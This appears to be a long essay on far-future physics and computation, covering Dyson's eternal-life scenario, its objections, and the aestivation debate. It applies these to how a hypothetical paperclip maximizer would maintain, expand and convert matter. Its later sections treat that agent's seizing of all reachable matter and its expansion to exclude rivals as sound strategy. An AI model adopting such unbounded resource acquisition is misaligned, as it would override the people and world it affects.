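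The unevenness can be arbitrarily small, but it has to persist, and constant dark energy would smooth it away exponentially fast. Their solution also needs space to be infinite and open, which means curved like a saddle. So this energy supply is available in our universe only if dark energy disappears and space has that shape.

A finite supply of energy may still allow an unlimited amount of thought. *Universe creation on a computer* follows the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler in making Dyson's point that the energy needed per bit can fall to zero along with the temperature.

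### A temperature that stops falling

Constant dark energy invalidates Dyson's assumption that the sky keeps cooling forever. Nothing can usefully cool below the de Sitter temperature, so erasing each bit takes a fixed minimum amount of energy, and a finite energy store is enough to erase only a finite number of bits. According to Krauss and Starkman, the cosmologists J. Richard Gott, Barrow and Tipler had independently noticed the same problem.

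Dyson agreed with Krauss and Starkman about an accelerating universe but went on disputing the case without acceleration, Overbye (2002) reports in *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*. He also suggested that our descendants might rearrange the galaxies to keep more of them from disappearing. That would enlarge the store of fuel but would not lower the temperature. In 2019, the year before he died, Dyson told the cosmologist Katie Mack that "everything I wrote was wrong". Mack (2020), in *Freeman Dyson’s Quest for Eternal Life*, points out that his calculations had been sound given what was known in 1979. Dyson said of an accelerating universe, "Essentially nothing happens after a finite time."

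Freese and Kinney make the optimistic assumption that a quantum computer could replace a mind's complexity Q with the logarithm of Q. For a human-sized mind, that would cut the power needed by a factor of about 10^21. The fuel would last far longer, but the number of thoughts would still be finite.

Freese and Kinney's main reply is that dark energy may not be constant. Dyson's schedule needs surroundings that cool faster than t^(-1/3). They show that if w, dark energy's pressure-to-density ratio, stays at any fixed value above −1, the horizon's temperature eventually falls as 1/t, which is fast enough. The difference from −1 can be tiny, because a mind with unlimited time can wait for the cooling. If w is −0.99, the horizon's temperature takes about a trillion years to halve for the first time, by their formula.

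They also consider dark energy that comes from a field φ whose energy density varies as φ^n, with n negative. The horizon's temperature then falls as t^-q, where

q = |n|/(4 + |n|)

and q has to be more than 1/3, so n must be below −2. With n = −1 the temperature still falls to zero, but too slowly for a mind that follows Dyson's schedule.

Barrow and Hervik seem to contradict this, since they expect information processing to die out if the expansion keeps accelerating, even when dark energy weakens. But they ask whether the universe keeps supplying new energy, while Freese and Kinney ask whether a fixed store of energy can last. The table combines their answers.

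| Future of dark energy | Can stored fuel support endless thought? | Does uneven expansion supply endless fuel? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | No | No |
| Weakens, but expansion keeps accelerating | Yes, if it weakens fast enough | Probably not |
| Disappears, and space is flat | Yes | Not by the method above |
| Disappears, and space is open and infinite | Yes | Yes |

Astronomers have only weak evidence that dark energy is changing. And Krauss and Starkman would put "no" in every row of the middle column, because their other objections don't depend on dark energy.

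### The alarm clock

Dyson's mind has to sleep to get rid of its heat, and it needs an alarm clock to wake it. A clock that keeps time also gives off heat, so under Dyson's own rules it has a minimum operating temperature, and it can't sleep to get around that limit. A better clock might use energy only when it rings, but a mind on Dyson's schedule has to wake an unlimited number of times. Krauss and Starkman argue that the energy per ring cannot keep shrinking, so the rings alone would eventually use up the mind's stored energy.

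In their article, Krauss and Starkman imagine a clock made of two small balls that drift towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. For a longer sleep, the balls have to move more slowly. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that nobody can fix both the position and the speed of a ball exactly, and over time even a tiny error in speed becomes a large error in position. After a time t, the position of a ball of mass m is uncertain by at least roughly √(ħt/m). The clock becomes useless when this is as large as the starting distance d, so it can measure at most about

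t ≈ md²/ħ

For one-kilogram balls a metre apart, that is 3 × 10^26 years. This rough calculation ignores the balls' gravity, which would pull them together in about a day. A heavier and larger clock lasts longer, but no finite clock of this kind lasts forever.

Clocks also break, and if nobody is awake to mend the clock, the sleeper never wakes. Spare clocks postpone this, but Krauss and Starkman note that a finite supply of matter can do so only for a finite time.

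They see a similar danger for the sleeper. Brooks (1999) explains their argument in *Receding stars will leave us out in the cold*. Contact with the surroundings normally damps random quantum fluctuations, so in a mind cut off from its surroundings, fluctuations would eventually scramble the data. Dyson told Brooks that in a mind made of drifting dust grains "quantum fluctuations are unimportant". That design may protect the sleeper's memory, but it does not provide a clock. Krauss and Starkman allow that some other clock design might stay above the quantum limit forever, possibly as part of the organism itself, though nobody had proposed a specific mechanism.

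### Losing thermal contact

Krauss and Starkman object to Dyson's assumption that a mind can always exchange heat with its surroundings. They show that each electron will meet only a finite number of microwave background photons in all future time, because the photons are spreading out. A free electron now scatters one about every 4,000 years. If dark energy is constant, the electron will meet roughly 1.5 million more, and after about 80 billion years the expected number of further meetings will be less than one. (These figures are calculated from the standard scattering rate.) A larger body will keep meeting photons for longer, but not forever.

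Radiating heat also becomes harder as the temperature falls. Any object of fixed size has gaps between its possible energies. Once kT is much smaller than these gaps, the object can hardly radiate, and Dyson's formula for the maximum radiation no longer applies. The object's isolation from its surroundings also undermines reversible computation, which avoids a minimum release of heat only if the computer stays in equilibrium with a heat bath. Krauss and Starkman see one solution, which is for the object to grow with the universe, but they warn that this has its own difficulties.

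Dyson's preferred body, a cloud of dust grains held together by electric or gravitational forces, grows as it cools. The energy between grains falls in inverse proportion to their distance, so halving the temperature doubles the cloud's size. The typical wavelength of its heat radiation also doubles, so the cloud never becomes small compared with that wavelength. Dyson describes the growth in his 2001 reply, but the comparison with the wavelength is an inference. The growth helps the cloud emit heat, but it does not restore contact with a background whose photons have almost all gone.

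### A finite number of states

Krauss and Starkman consider their last argument the most general. A mind that erases memories or gives off heat ends each computation in a lower energy state. To do this infinitely many times on finite energy, it needs an infinite series of states with ever smaller energy gaps between them, and no finite system has one. The mind could avoid losing energy by computing reversibly and never erasing anything. But it has access to only a finite number of particles, so its memory has a finite number of arrangements, and eventually it can only repeat itself. They allow that this might be "nirvana" but do not count it as life.

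Dyson accepted that the argument holds for digital systems and for systems of fixed size. These systems have a finite energy gap above their lowest states, and once the temperature is far below that gap, they can store information but no longer process it. He denied that the argument applies to an analog mind, which works with continuous quantities such as the positions and speeds of dust grains.

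In Dyson's cloud, the space available to each grain grows as L³, where L is the size of the cloud. The temperature falls as 1/L, so a typical grain's momentum falls as 1/√L, and the range of possible momenta in three dimensions shrinks as L^(-3/2). The number of quantum states per grain is proportional to the space times the momentum range, so it grows as L^(3/2). Dyson states this result without showing the steps. The cloud keeps gaining states as it cools, so it has no lowest state and no energy gap. He also cites a theorem by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that a simple analog device can measure some quantities no digital computer can calculate. He says the theorem does not prove his case and only makes it less surprising.

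Krauss and Starkman answered that "over the long haul life is digital". Krauss also told Overbye that nobody knows whether a creature like the cloud can exist. The objection is fair because Dyson counted the states but did not show how a mind would use them. Extra states let a grain hold more information only if something can tell them apart. Even then, doubling the cloud's size adds only 1.5 bits per grain. On Dyson's example schedule, each grain would gain about 170 bits between the years 10^10 and 10^100.

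The cloud also needs room to grow. If dark energy is constant, it pulls apart an Earth-mass cloud once its radius exceeds about five light years, unless something stronger than gravity holds the cloud together. The analog reply is therefore useful mainly in a universe where dark energy fades. (The figures for the cloud's memory and size come from arithmetic.)

Freese and Kinney defend Dyson differently. They argue that the cosmic horizon sets a minimum energy, because no wave longer than the distance to the horizon can behave as an ordinary quantum state. If the horizon moves outwards, that minimum falls, and new states appear below the old ones. They agree with Krauss and Starkman that this argument fails when dark energy is constant. They call it speculative, and doubt that a system that keeps gaining states this way is really finite. They also concede that if the expansion keeps accelerating,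 a mind's memory can't grow forever, because any extra material it would need has gone beyond the horizon.

According to the mailing-list post *Re: "analog computer" = useless hypothesis?*, the physicist Lee Smolin suggested another kind of memory, one that stores information in a system's topology, the features that stretching does not change. For example, a knot in a closed loop of string stays the same knot however long the loop becomes. Cooling or expansion would not degrade such a record, but a durable record alone is not enough for a mind to go on thinking.

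### What the objections mean for a repair machine

Repetition is harmless to a machine that only inspects and repairs. Each time it finishes with a clip, it should return to the state it started in, ready for the next one. Having the same thoughts again and again might make an immortal life worthless, but it is a fair description of routine maintenance. (None of the physicists above discusses maintenance, so the rest of this comparison is inference and arithmetic.)

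Even a thinking caretaker would not run out of new states during the period that matters. A memory of about 135 bits has enough arrangements to give a different one to every moment of thought on Dyson's schedule up to the year 10^100. The shortage of states would become serious only over an endless future. A caretaker that reached that point could no longer deal with anything new, and its thinking would be reduced to automatic repair.

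The limit on energy does apply to a repair machine, because repair uses fuel. Suppose the maximizer stores hydrogen equal to 1% of the mass of its clips. Fusing that hydrogen into iron would release about 8 × 10^9 joules for each one-gram clip. If iron atoms tunnel as quickly as Dyson estimated, and the machine uses only the theoretical minimum power to keep the clip from rounding off, the fuel would last about 10^78 years. Real machines would use far more energy, and proton decay could destroy both the hydrogen and the clips much sooner. But a maximizer that wanted its clips to last forever would fail because of the energy limit that Krauss and Starkman describe.

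The minimum temperature hardly matters by comparison. A caretaker that wakes for only about ninety reviews can think at room temperature, so it doesn't need the sky to keep cooling. Running warm also solves most of the thermal contact problem, because a warm body radiates into an empty sky whether or not any photons come back. A very cold machine could write its errors onto spare blank memory instead of turning them into heat. Isolation doesn't change the estimates for the clips, because Dyson's tunnelling time doesn't assume that the surroundings slow the process.

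The alarm clock objection is harder to dismiss, because a caretaker that sleeps for most of the future has to wake at the right times. If it wakes ninety times instead of an unlimited number, the argument about energy no longer applies, but the clock could still break. A maximizer could use damage as the trigger, with a latch that holds back a spring until a clip changes shape. The latch uses no power while it waits. If it is built to release the spring when it fails, a broken latch causes an unnecessary inspection instead of an endless sleep. Several latches would be safer than one, because a spring can also weld itself shut.

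A black hole would make a good clock for waking at set times. It needs no power, has no parts to wear out, and ends in a burst that a sensor could easily detect. A hole with about a fiftieth of the Moon's mass would burst after 10^40 years. Nobody knows how to make a black hole of a chosen mass, but the earlier clocks would need a manageable amount of matter. A set with one clock for every tenfold increase in the universe's age up to 10^67 years would take about two Suns' worth. Each clock needs more than twice the mass of the one before, so clocks for much later times would need impractical amounts. A clock for the year 10^100 would need about as much matter as a galaxy.

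## How much computation stored energy can buy, and whether waiting buys more

If dark energy is constant, a finite store of fuel can erase only a finite number of bits. Estimates of that number far exceed what a caretaker of paperclips would need. Some physicists and philosophers argue that a civilization should save its fuel for a colder era, when each joule will erase more bits. Others reply that it has no reason to sit idle in the meantime.

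### Limits on the total

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, asked how much computing all the matter in the universe could have done since the Big Bang. He used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which says that a system with average energy E above its lowest state can perform at most

2E/πħ

operations per second. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, could therefore manage about 5 × 10^50. For all the matter within reach of light since the Big Bang, Lloyd gets no more than 10^120 operations. That matter could hold about 10^90 bits at once, or perhaps 10^120 if gravity can also store information. By his deliberately high estimate, all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed some 10^31 operations. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, which derives limits of the same kind, warns that engineers may never reach them.

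Lloyd's figure of 10^120 is the total number of operations the universe could have performed so far, and it does not limit future computation. An operation needs energy but does not have to use it up, so matter that lasts longer can compute more. At the maximum speed allowed by the Margolus–Levitin theorem, matter with the mass of the Sun would pass 10^120 operations in about 3 × 10^31 years. Erasing bits, however, does use up free energy.

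In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman estimated how much energy could be collected in the future. They imagine self-copying machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The machines could do this by squeezing matter into tiny black holes, which evaporate almost at once. With constant dark energy, a beam gets home only if it starts from less than half the distance to the cosmic horizon, a region with an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. Expansion stretches the radiation on the way, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The total collected is therefore a sixty-fourth of the energy in matter now inside the horizon, or 3.5 × 10^67 joules. At the de Sitter temperature, that is enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

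This total and Lloyd's are close for a simple reason. Apart from small factors, each is the square of the universe's age, or of the similar time 1/H, measured in units of the Planck time, 5 × 10^-44 seconds. (Krauss and Starkman remark on the match but don't explain it.)

The machines could also compute where they are and send home only the results. Krauss and Starkman estimate that this would allow about a sixth as much computation as computing at home, because each machine has only a limited time before it loses contact. If dark energy grew denser with time, the horizon would get warmer and computing early would be better. With w at −1.2, they find that computing on the spot could allow up to 10^10 times as much computation as computing at home.

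Ćirković and Radujkov (*On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*) divide the energy in a single star's mass by Landauer's bound at today's sky temperature. They call the result conservative because the calculation ignores reversible computation.

| Source | What the limit counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | Operations by all matter since the Big Bang | 10^120 |
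| Lloyd | Bits that matter and radiation could hold at once | 10^90 |
| *Universal Limits on Computation* | Bits one observer can process in all future time | 1.35 × 10^120 |
| Ćirković and Radujkov | Bits processed by using up one Sun's mass at 2.7 K | 7 × 10^69 |

A human-like mind that spent 90,000 years reviewing the clips would erase about 2 × 10^35 bits, if it produced entropy as fast as a person does. A society as complex as humanity would erase about 3 × 10^45 bits. Even at today's temperature, the energy in one star's mass could power the society's reviews 10^24 times. This comparison is a calculation based on Dyson's estimates of complexity. So a shortage of computation would not stop a maximizer from thinking.

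### The case for waiting

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilizations may be aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through the hot season, and that this is why nobody has seen any. A joule can erase at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits, so if the temperature falls by a factor of 10^30, the same joule can erase 10^30 times as many. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth could power more erasures in the far future than the whole observable universe could today.

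No machine that has to finish by a deadline gets the full factor, because its own waste heat keeps it warmer than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues treat a civilization as a black sphere of radius r that uses power P. Its temperature settles at

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_dS⁴]^(1/4)

where σ is the constant that relates a body's temperature to the heat it radiates, and T_dS is the de Sitter temperature. They take a supercluster with a radius of 50 megaparsecs, or 163 million light years. Using a single watt would keep it at 2.8 × 10^-11 K, which is still 10^19 times warmer than the floor.

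A machine that uses less power runs colder, but cutting its power by a factor of 10,000 lowers its temperature only by a factor of 10. It can then erase ten times as many bits in total with the same fuel. With a fixed deadline, the machine erases the most bits by spreading its fuel evenly over the time available, and the total grows as the fourth root of that time.

Sandberg and colleagues work out three cases in which a civilization uses up the ordinary matter of one supercluster. The extreme case's duration and all the gains in the table are calculated from their figures.

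| Case | Temperature | Power | Duration | Bits erased | Gain over using the fuel at 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons decay | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W, like a dim red dwarf | 10^33 years | 10^80 as printed; about 10^90 by their formula | About 4 × 10^5 |
| Run at 10^-8 K | 10^-8 K | 10^10 W, like a large power plant | 5.7 × 10^44 years | 10^93 | About 3 × 10^8 |
| Run as cold as possible | Near 10^-30 K | About 10^-75 W | About 10^130 years | 10^115 | About 10^30 |

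The printed 10^80 must be a mistake. Using 5.7 × 10^21 watts for 10^33 years takes 1.8 × 10^62 joules, and dividing that by kT ln 2 at 7.6 × 10^-6 K gives 2.5 × 10^90. The other two totals agree with the formula.

Proton decay could reduce the gain from waiting from a factor of 10^30 to about 360,000. If protons last about 10^33 years, only the first case is possible, because in the other two the fuel and the machines would decay long before the work was done. The civilization would also have no reason to wait a trillion years, because the sky cools to 7.6 × 10^-6 K in roughly 200 billion years, and after that the machine's own heat sets its temperature. A proton lifetime of 10^34 years would raise the total computation by less than a factor of two.

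All three cases assume that the civilization can turn mass completely into energy. If it could only fuse hydrogen into iron, the first case would yield about 1/34 as many erasures.

The coldest case has a further problem. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. But the typical wavelength of radiation that cold is hundreds of times the width of the supercluster. Objects much smaller than the wavelength radiate far less than the formula for a black sphere predicts, so the real delay would probably be longer. (The objection is an inference, though it resembles Krauss and Starkman's point about very cold objects of fixed size.)

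Distance also slows such a civilization. A message takes about 326 million years to cross the supercluster, so a mind spanning it could exchange some 10^25 successive messages end to end in 10^34 years. This delay doesn't affect a machine that repairs one pile of clips, because it can work without messages from the rest of the supercluster.

### Memory that rarely needs repair

Sandberg and colleagues also estimate how much memory a supercluster could hold. They divide 10^43 kilograms of matter into ever smaller bits until the barriers that hold the bits in place are too weak. At today's sky temperature, heat sets the limit at 10^61 bits. Near the de Sitter temperature, tunnelling sets it at 10^75 bits, each up to 13 centimetres across. But each of those bits would have to be lighter than an electron, and nobody knows how to confine anything so light reliably enough to store information.

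The practical limit is about 10^69 bits, or roughly one per atom. For bits that heavy, the barrier height has a safety margin of 15 orders of magnitude. Citing Dyson's tunnelling estimate, Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilization would still need error correction and repair, but "the rate can be very low". They add that no civilization can wait forever, because slow processes will eventually damage its machines and data.

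Their figures show how low the rate could be. Suppose each of 10^69 atoms slips out of place once in 10^65 years, and each repair leaves a 230-bit record of where the atom was. Over the 5.7 × 10^44 years of the second case, repair would erase about 10^51 bits, out of a total of 10^93. The same arithmetic applies to atoms in paperclips. If Dyson's rate is right, the records from repairing them would use a negligible part of the supply. (This is an inference, and it leaves out the energy needed to find and move the atoms.)

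### The reply

Bennett and colleagues argue that the case for waiting rests on confusing energy with negentropy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of data at any temperature, so the entropy from erasure can go into any system below its maximum entropy, not only into the sky. The present universe is full of such systems.

Consider two iron blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 200 K. Each has a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin, which takes a little over two kilograms of iron. An engine running on the temperature difference can power a bit-eraser that puts its waste entropy into the colder block. The engine stops when both blocks are at 300 K. Their combined entropy has then risen by 118 joules per kelvin, which is enough to absorb 1.2 × 10^25 erased bits. The sky's temperature does not come into it, so the number is the same today as in a trillion years. (The temperatures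 and sizes in this example are illustrative, but the method is Bennett and colleagues'.)

The blocks still contain all the heat they started with, and a machine can use it later by running an engine between them and the cold sky. For a store of heat with capacity C and temperature T_R under a sky at temperature T, Bennett and colleagues show that the number of bits it can erase is

N = (C/k ln 2) [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

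Together the blocks have a capacity of 2,000 joules per kelvin. Under today's sky they would erase 2.2 × 10^28 bits. At the de Sitter temperature they would erase 2.3 × 10^58, about 10^30 times as many, just as Sandberg and colleagues claim. (Real iron holds less heat when it is cold, which lowers both numbers but leaves the ratio enormous.)

At this stage, running the engine too often greatly reduces how many more bits a machine can erase. Suppose the machine uses the blocks at once and cools them to 2.7 K. If it then waits for the sky's temperature to halve before running its engine again, it erases another 6.4 × 10^25 bits. If it covers the same drop in two equal steps, it erases 2.8 × 10^25, and in a hundred steps only 5 × 10^23. The extra erasures approach zero as the steps get smaller, because each tiny temperature difference yields so little work.

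The two sides agree about heat that goes into the sky but disagree about whether anyone has to put it there now. Had the two blocks stayed at 400 K and 200 K until the sky reached its coldest, they would have powered just 1.2 × 10^25 more bit erasures than they will from 300 K, which is the number the machine performed early. Each early erasure therefore reduces the number of later erasures by one, whereas on the aestivation argument it would reduce it by 10^30. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a blog post about the reply, Hanson says that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal".

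On Bennett and colleagues' account, waiting pays only after two conditions hold:

- The civilization controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent any wasteful exchange of heat within that matter or between it and the sky.
- It has used up every difference within that matter, so that everything is at the same temperature.

Even then, a civilization can put off waiting by trapping background radiation. A large empty box fills with this radiation at the present temperature and keeps it while the sky outside cools. The trapped radiation is a limited store of heat, like the iron blocks, and a machine can put entropy into it without losing track of it. At 2.7 K, the radiation in a box with sides of about 320 kilometres has the same heat capacity as the two blocks in the example. The civilization can keep building boxes until it runs out of matter for the walls.

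The reply is convincing as thermodynamics, but the bits that a civilization can erase early without reducing what it can erase later are a tiny part of the total, one part in 10^33 in the iron example. Nearly all the erasures still come from waiting, so the reply does not change most of the 10^30 gain. It does weaken the aestivation argument as an explanation for the empty sky, because aliens who lose nothing by being active have no reason to stay inactive while they wait.

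The free erasures also depend on keeping the waste heat in. A warm block that leaks heat into today's sky loses its future value, and no one knows how to insulate anything for 200 billion years. Bennett and colleagues list the limits of insulation among the problems they leave open, along with the finite size of atoms, the slow exchange of heat with an ever thinner background, and the finite number of ways that radiation can vibrate in a limited volume. They say it is unclear whether there would still be a reason to wait in a more realistic model.

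They also point out that working slowly, which reduces friction, has a drawback for a computer. If errors arrive at a steady rate, a slower operation collects more of them. With a loss of a/τ from friction and bτ from errors, the best time per operation is

τ = √(a/b)

and it does not depend on waiting for a colder sky. (They describe the trade-off in words, and the formula is its simplest version.) Hanson's advice to aliens is to run slowly but start as soon as possible.

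Sandberg told Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized his argument fairly. Neither he nor his co-authors seem to have published an answer.

### What waiting is worth to a maximizer

Bennett and colleagues' conclusion also applies to arranging matter. A maximizer can therefore bend wire and repair clips now without giving up a larger reward later, as long as it doesn't release its waste heat into a warm sky.

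For repair, even the bonus from a cold sky is small. Even at 2.7 K, moving an atom takes about 200 times as much energy as erasing the record of its position. If the machine recovers none of the energy it uses to move atoms, waiting for the coldest possible sky reduces the total by less than half a percent. A civilization that wanted to think as much as possible would have far more to gain from the delay. (This comparison is an inference from the energies involved.)

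Both sides agree that waiting to collect matter would be a serious mistake. Sandberg and colleagues' civilizations expand first and sleep afterwards, because the expansion of the universe carries matter out of reach. The horizon is about 18 billion light years away, so each year of delay puts roughly one part in 6 billion of the reachable matter beyond even the fastest probe. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms of matter, 36 times as much as probes at half the speed of light, though most of it is dark matter, which can't be made into paperclips.

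Starlight is a smaller loss. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates about 0.07% of its mass in its lifetime, which hardly matters to a civilization that can turn mass directly into energy. A maximizer that relied on fusion could extract at most 0.9% of the mass as energy, so it would lose about a thirteenth of its fuel by letting the stars burn.

The reply adds a reason to seize matter that would otherwise be worthless. Cold, inert material with no free energy can still absorb entropy or serve as walls for boxes of trapped radiation. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the sky is an extra incentive to control as much of the universe as possible, "even the parts that are thermalized and inert". A paperclip maximizer already wants every atom it can turn into iron, so for ordinary matter this changes little. It matters more for an agent with a modest goal,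 such as keeping a fixed number of clips safe, because that agent might otherwise have left most of the universe alone.

Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization could in principle increase the mass of its supercluster about 2,700 times by bringing in distant matter, but would use up more than 92% of the reachable mass to move the rest. That could be worthwhile for a civilization whose parts need to stay in contact, but a paperclip maximizer values clips equally wherever they are, so it should make them where the matter already is.

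*Hidden universal expansion*, a post by one of the aestivation paper's authors, acknowledges that even a sleeping civilization should keep automated processes running to collect the gas between galaxies and stop stars from drifting away. Collecting gas requires only automatic machinery and ends once the maximizer has turned the gas into clips. Hanson adds that a civilization would need to stay active enough to watch for and respond to attacks.

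## How much upkeep different goals would justify

A paperclip maximizer could do far more repair and computation than its clips seem to need. How much it should do depends on what counts toward its goal, and descriptions of the maximizer differ on that.

### Four goals

One possible goal is to maximize the number of clips ever made. A passage on LessWrong phrases the goal as "paperclips being made in the future". On a literal reading, a clip counts as soon as the agent finishes it, so maintaining it afterward is pointless. The agent would even gain by melting finished clips and making them again, so it would maintain its furnaces rather than its clips. Melting a gram of iron takes about 1,300 joules, and fusing a gram of hydrogen into iron releases 8 × 10^11 joules. One gram of fuel could therefore turn the same gram of iron into a new clip about 600 million times.

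Another goal is to maximize the size of the agent's paperclip collection, as in an older LessWrong entry. This goal requires a date for the count. If the date is 10^20 years away, upkeep is worthwhile only up to that date. The agent might do best to store its metal in large lumps, whose exact shape doesn't matter, and bend it into clips just before the count. It would also have to preserve a factory, some fuel and a clock until then. If the date is so late that nothing can survive, every plan scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

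A time-weighted count like the current one on LessWrong can justify a great deal of upkeep, since every extra second adds to the total.

The last goal is a fixed number of clips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book, uses the example of ten. An agent that only has to make ten clips needs no upkeep afterwards, but one that has to keep ten in existence can use almost everything within reach for upkeep. The clips weigh ten grams, and all other matter is useful to this agent only as shielding, spare parts, fuel or guards.

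Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilizations with limited goals might stay at home and wait for a colder universe, since local matter could eventually supply all they want. They also call this risky, because more expansionist civilizations may exist nearby. An agent with ten paperclips to protect might therefore expand just to keep others away.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a maximizer has enough matter for N clips, and an unattended clip lasts a time T0 on average. If the maximizer turns everything into clips, its time-weighted count is N × T0. If it spends a share f of the matter on upkeep, it has fewer clips, but each lasts a longer time T1:

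(1 − f) × N × T1

Upkeep is worthwhile when this is more than N × T0, which means

f < 1 − T0/T1

If upkeep doubles a clip's life, it is worth up to half of all matter. If it makes clips last ten times as long, it is worth up to 90%, and a thousandfold extension is worth up to 99.9%. (No source seems to state this rule, but it follows directly from the definition of the goal.)

These are the largest amounts of upkeep worth doing, and the maximizer should do less if it can. If it can choose the amount, it should add upkeep only as long as each extra 1% taken from the clips makes the remaining clips last more than 1% longer.

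Under the rule, a second in the far future is worth as much as a second now. A steady risk of total destruction would justify less upkeep. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-billion chance that every clip is destroyed, whatever the maximizer does. Clips built to last 10 billion years would then provide all but 0.0045% of the clip-seconds expected from clips that never wear out, so upkeep beyond that age would justify using at most 0.0045% of the matter. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilizations to have reduced such dangers to a minimum, which would leave them little reason to discount the future.

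### What a gram of fuel can pay for

Suppose the maximizer sets aside half of its matter as fuel, one gram for each one-gram clip. A gram has a rest energy of 9 × 10^13 joules. Spread evenly over 10^34 years, roughly the time protons might last, this gives each clip about 3 × 10^-28 watts. At 10^-8 K, Landauer's bound is about 10^-31 joules per bit erased, so the fuel is enough for about 3,000 erasures a second per clip.

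Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the sky will cool to 10^-8 K in around 270 billion years. The figure of 3,000 also depends on four generous assumptions:

- The machine turns all of the fuel's mass into energy. If it can only fuse hydrogen into iron, it gets about 27 erasures a second.
- The fuel lasts. If protons live for 10^34 years on average, the fuel decays along with the clips, and the steady supply falls to about 1,700 a second.
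- The machine works at Landauer's bound. If each erasure takes 1,000 kT, as a switching operation did in good computers of the 2010s, the machine gets about two a second.
- The machine stays at 10^-8 K while it gives off its own heat.

The last assumption is the least realistic. A machine using this much power would need a black sphere 200 kilometres in radius to stay at 10^-8 K, according to Sandberg and colleagues' formula for the temperature of a body that radiates a given power. Each clip would need its own sphere. If the clips instead lie in a pile 10 kilometres in radius whose surface radiates the heat, the temperature settles at about 0.002 K. Each clip then gets one erasure every 76 seconds instead of 3,000 a second.

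Even this is more than enough to repair the damage from nucleon decay. A one-gram clip loses a nucleon about every 17 billion years, and each decay displaces at most a few thousand atoms. Recording the positions of 3,000 atoms takes about 220,000 bits. Over the same 17 billion years, the clip's share of the fuel can power 7 × 10^15 erasures, 30 billion times the number of bits. If the machine also has to rely on fusion, lose fuel to decay and use 1,000 kT per erasure, it can still perform about 100,000 times as many erasures as it needs.

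The fuel also provides enough energy to move the atoms. Shifting 3,000 of them by one place takes about 8,000 eV, while the fuel supplies 938 million eV per decay, or about 5 million if the energy comes from fusion and the loss of fuel is included.

Annealing, which needs no records at all, is also affordable. If the machine heats a clip to 600 K whenever one atom in a thousand is out of place, it has to do so about 170 million times in 10^34 years. That takes the fusion energy of a twentieth of a gram of hydrogen. (All of this is arithmetic, and it leaves out the machines' own wear and the energy used for sensing.)

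### When affordable repair is worth buying

Even repair that uses few resources may not be worthwhile, because the break-even rule depends on how much longer the repair makes a clip last. The table applies the rule to three cases.

| Case | Life without upkeep, T0 | Life with upkeep, T1 | Largest share worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protons decay, and a worn clip counts in proportion to its remaining mass | 10^34 years | 10^34 years | Almost nothing |
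| Protons decay, and only clips of iron-56 count | 2 × 10^32 years | 10^34 years | 98% |
| Protons are stable, and iron tunnels at Dyson's rate | 10^65 years | 10^78 years | All but one part in 10^13 |

Repair can't replace the lost mass in the first case, but in the second the maximizer gains by recasting worn clips. The third case assumes a hydrogen supply equal to 1% of the clips' mass and a machine that uses the theoretical minimum power.

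The third case also has an odd consequence. If every clip needs the same small power to keep its shape, every clip-second uses the same amount of fuel, and the total depends only on how much fuel there is. Raising the fuel from 1% to 99% of the matter increases the total 99-fold, although it leaves only about a hundredth as many clips. A time-weighted maximizer in a universe of stable protons should therefore make a few clips and surround them with enormous reserves of hydrogen. This would look very little like a universe full of paperclips. (The result fails once something other than fuel limits a clip's life.)

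### Many small clips or fewer durable ones

The maximizer can also make clips last longer by making them larger, but then it gets fewer of them from the same metal. If it instead shrinks each clip to a tenth of its size in every dimension, it can make a thousand times as many, so total clip-years fall only if each clip lasts less than a thousandth as long. Whether that happens depends on what destroys the clips.

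| What ends a clip's life | Life of the small clip | Change in total clip-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of mass by proton decay | The same | 1,000 times as many |
| Even wear of the surface by dust | 1/10 | 100 times as many |
| Rounding by atoms moving through the metal | 1/1,000 | No change |
| Rounding by atoms moving along the surface | 1/10,000 | A tenth as many |

(The last two rows use standard scaling laws for hot metals, and nobody has tested them for tunnelling near absolute zero.)

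If proton decay comes first, the maximizer should make the smallest object that counts as a paperclip under its goal. Arun also expects small clips, but because machines that save material by making them would have an advantage over others if there were no central authority. An agent that counts clips has an incentive to make them small even if it has no competitors, so the definition of a paperclip matters a great deal. A clip that has to hold ordinary sheets of paper, for example, can't be made very small.

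At the extreme, a clip might contain only 100 iron atoms. One gram would make 10^20 of them, but a single decay could ruin one. With 5,600 nucleons, such a clip would last about 2 × 10^30 years on average. A machine that collected the broken clips and made new ones from the remains would raise the total about 5,600-fold, so recycling would be worth up to 99.98% of the matter. Very small clips therefore make automatic repair much more valuable. (A bare chain of iron atoms would probably crumple straight away, so the practical minimum is likely to be larger.)

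### Whether the maximizer converts itself

Computers and repair machines contain metal that could be clips. Suppose the maximizer has N clips and its remaining machines would make k more. If it keeps the machines, the clips last for a further time T1. If it converts them, it has N + k clips that last for a time T0. Conversion is the better choice when

k/N > T1/T0 − 1

If the maintenance machines have 1% of the clips' mass, a paperclip maximizer should convert them into paperclips once they can no longer extend the clips' remaining lifetimes by more than 1%. It has to do this before the fuel runs out, because making the last clips also takes energy.

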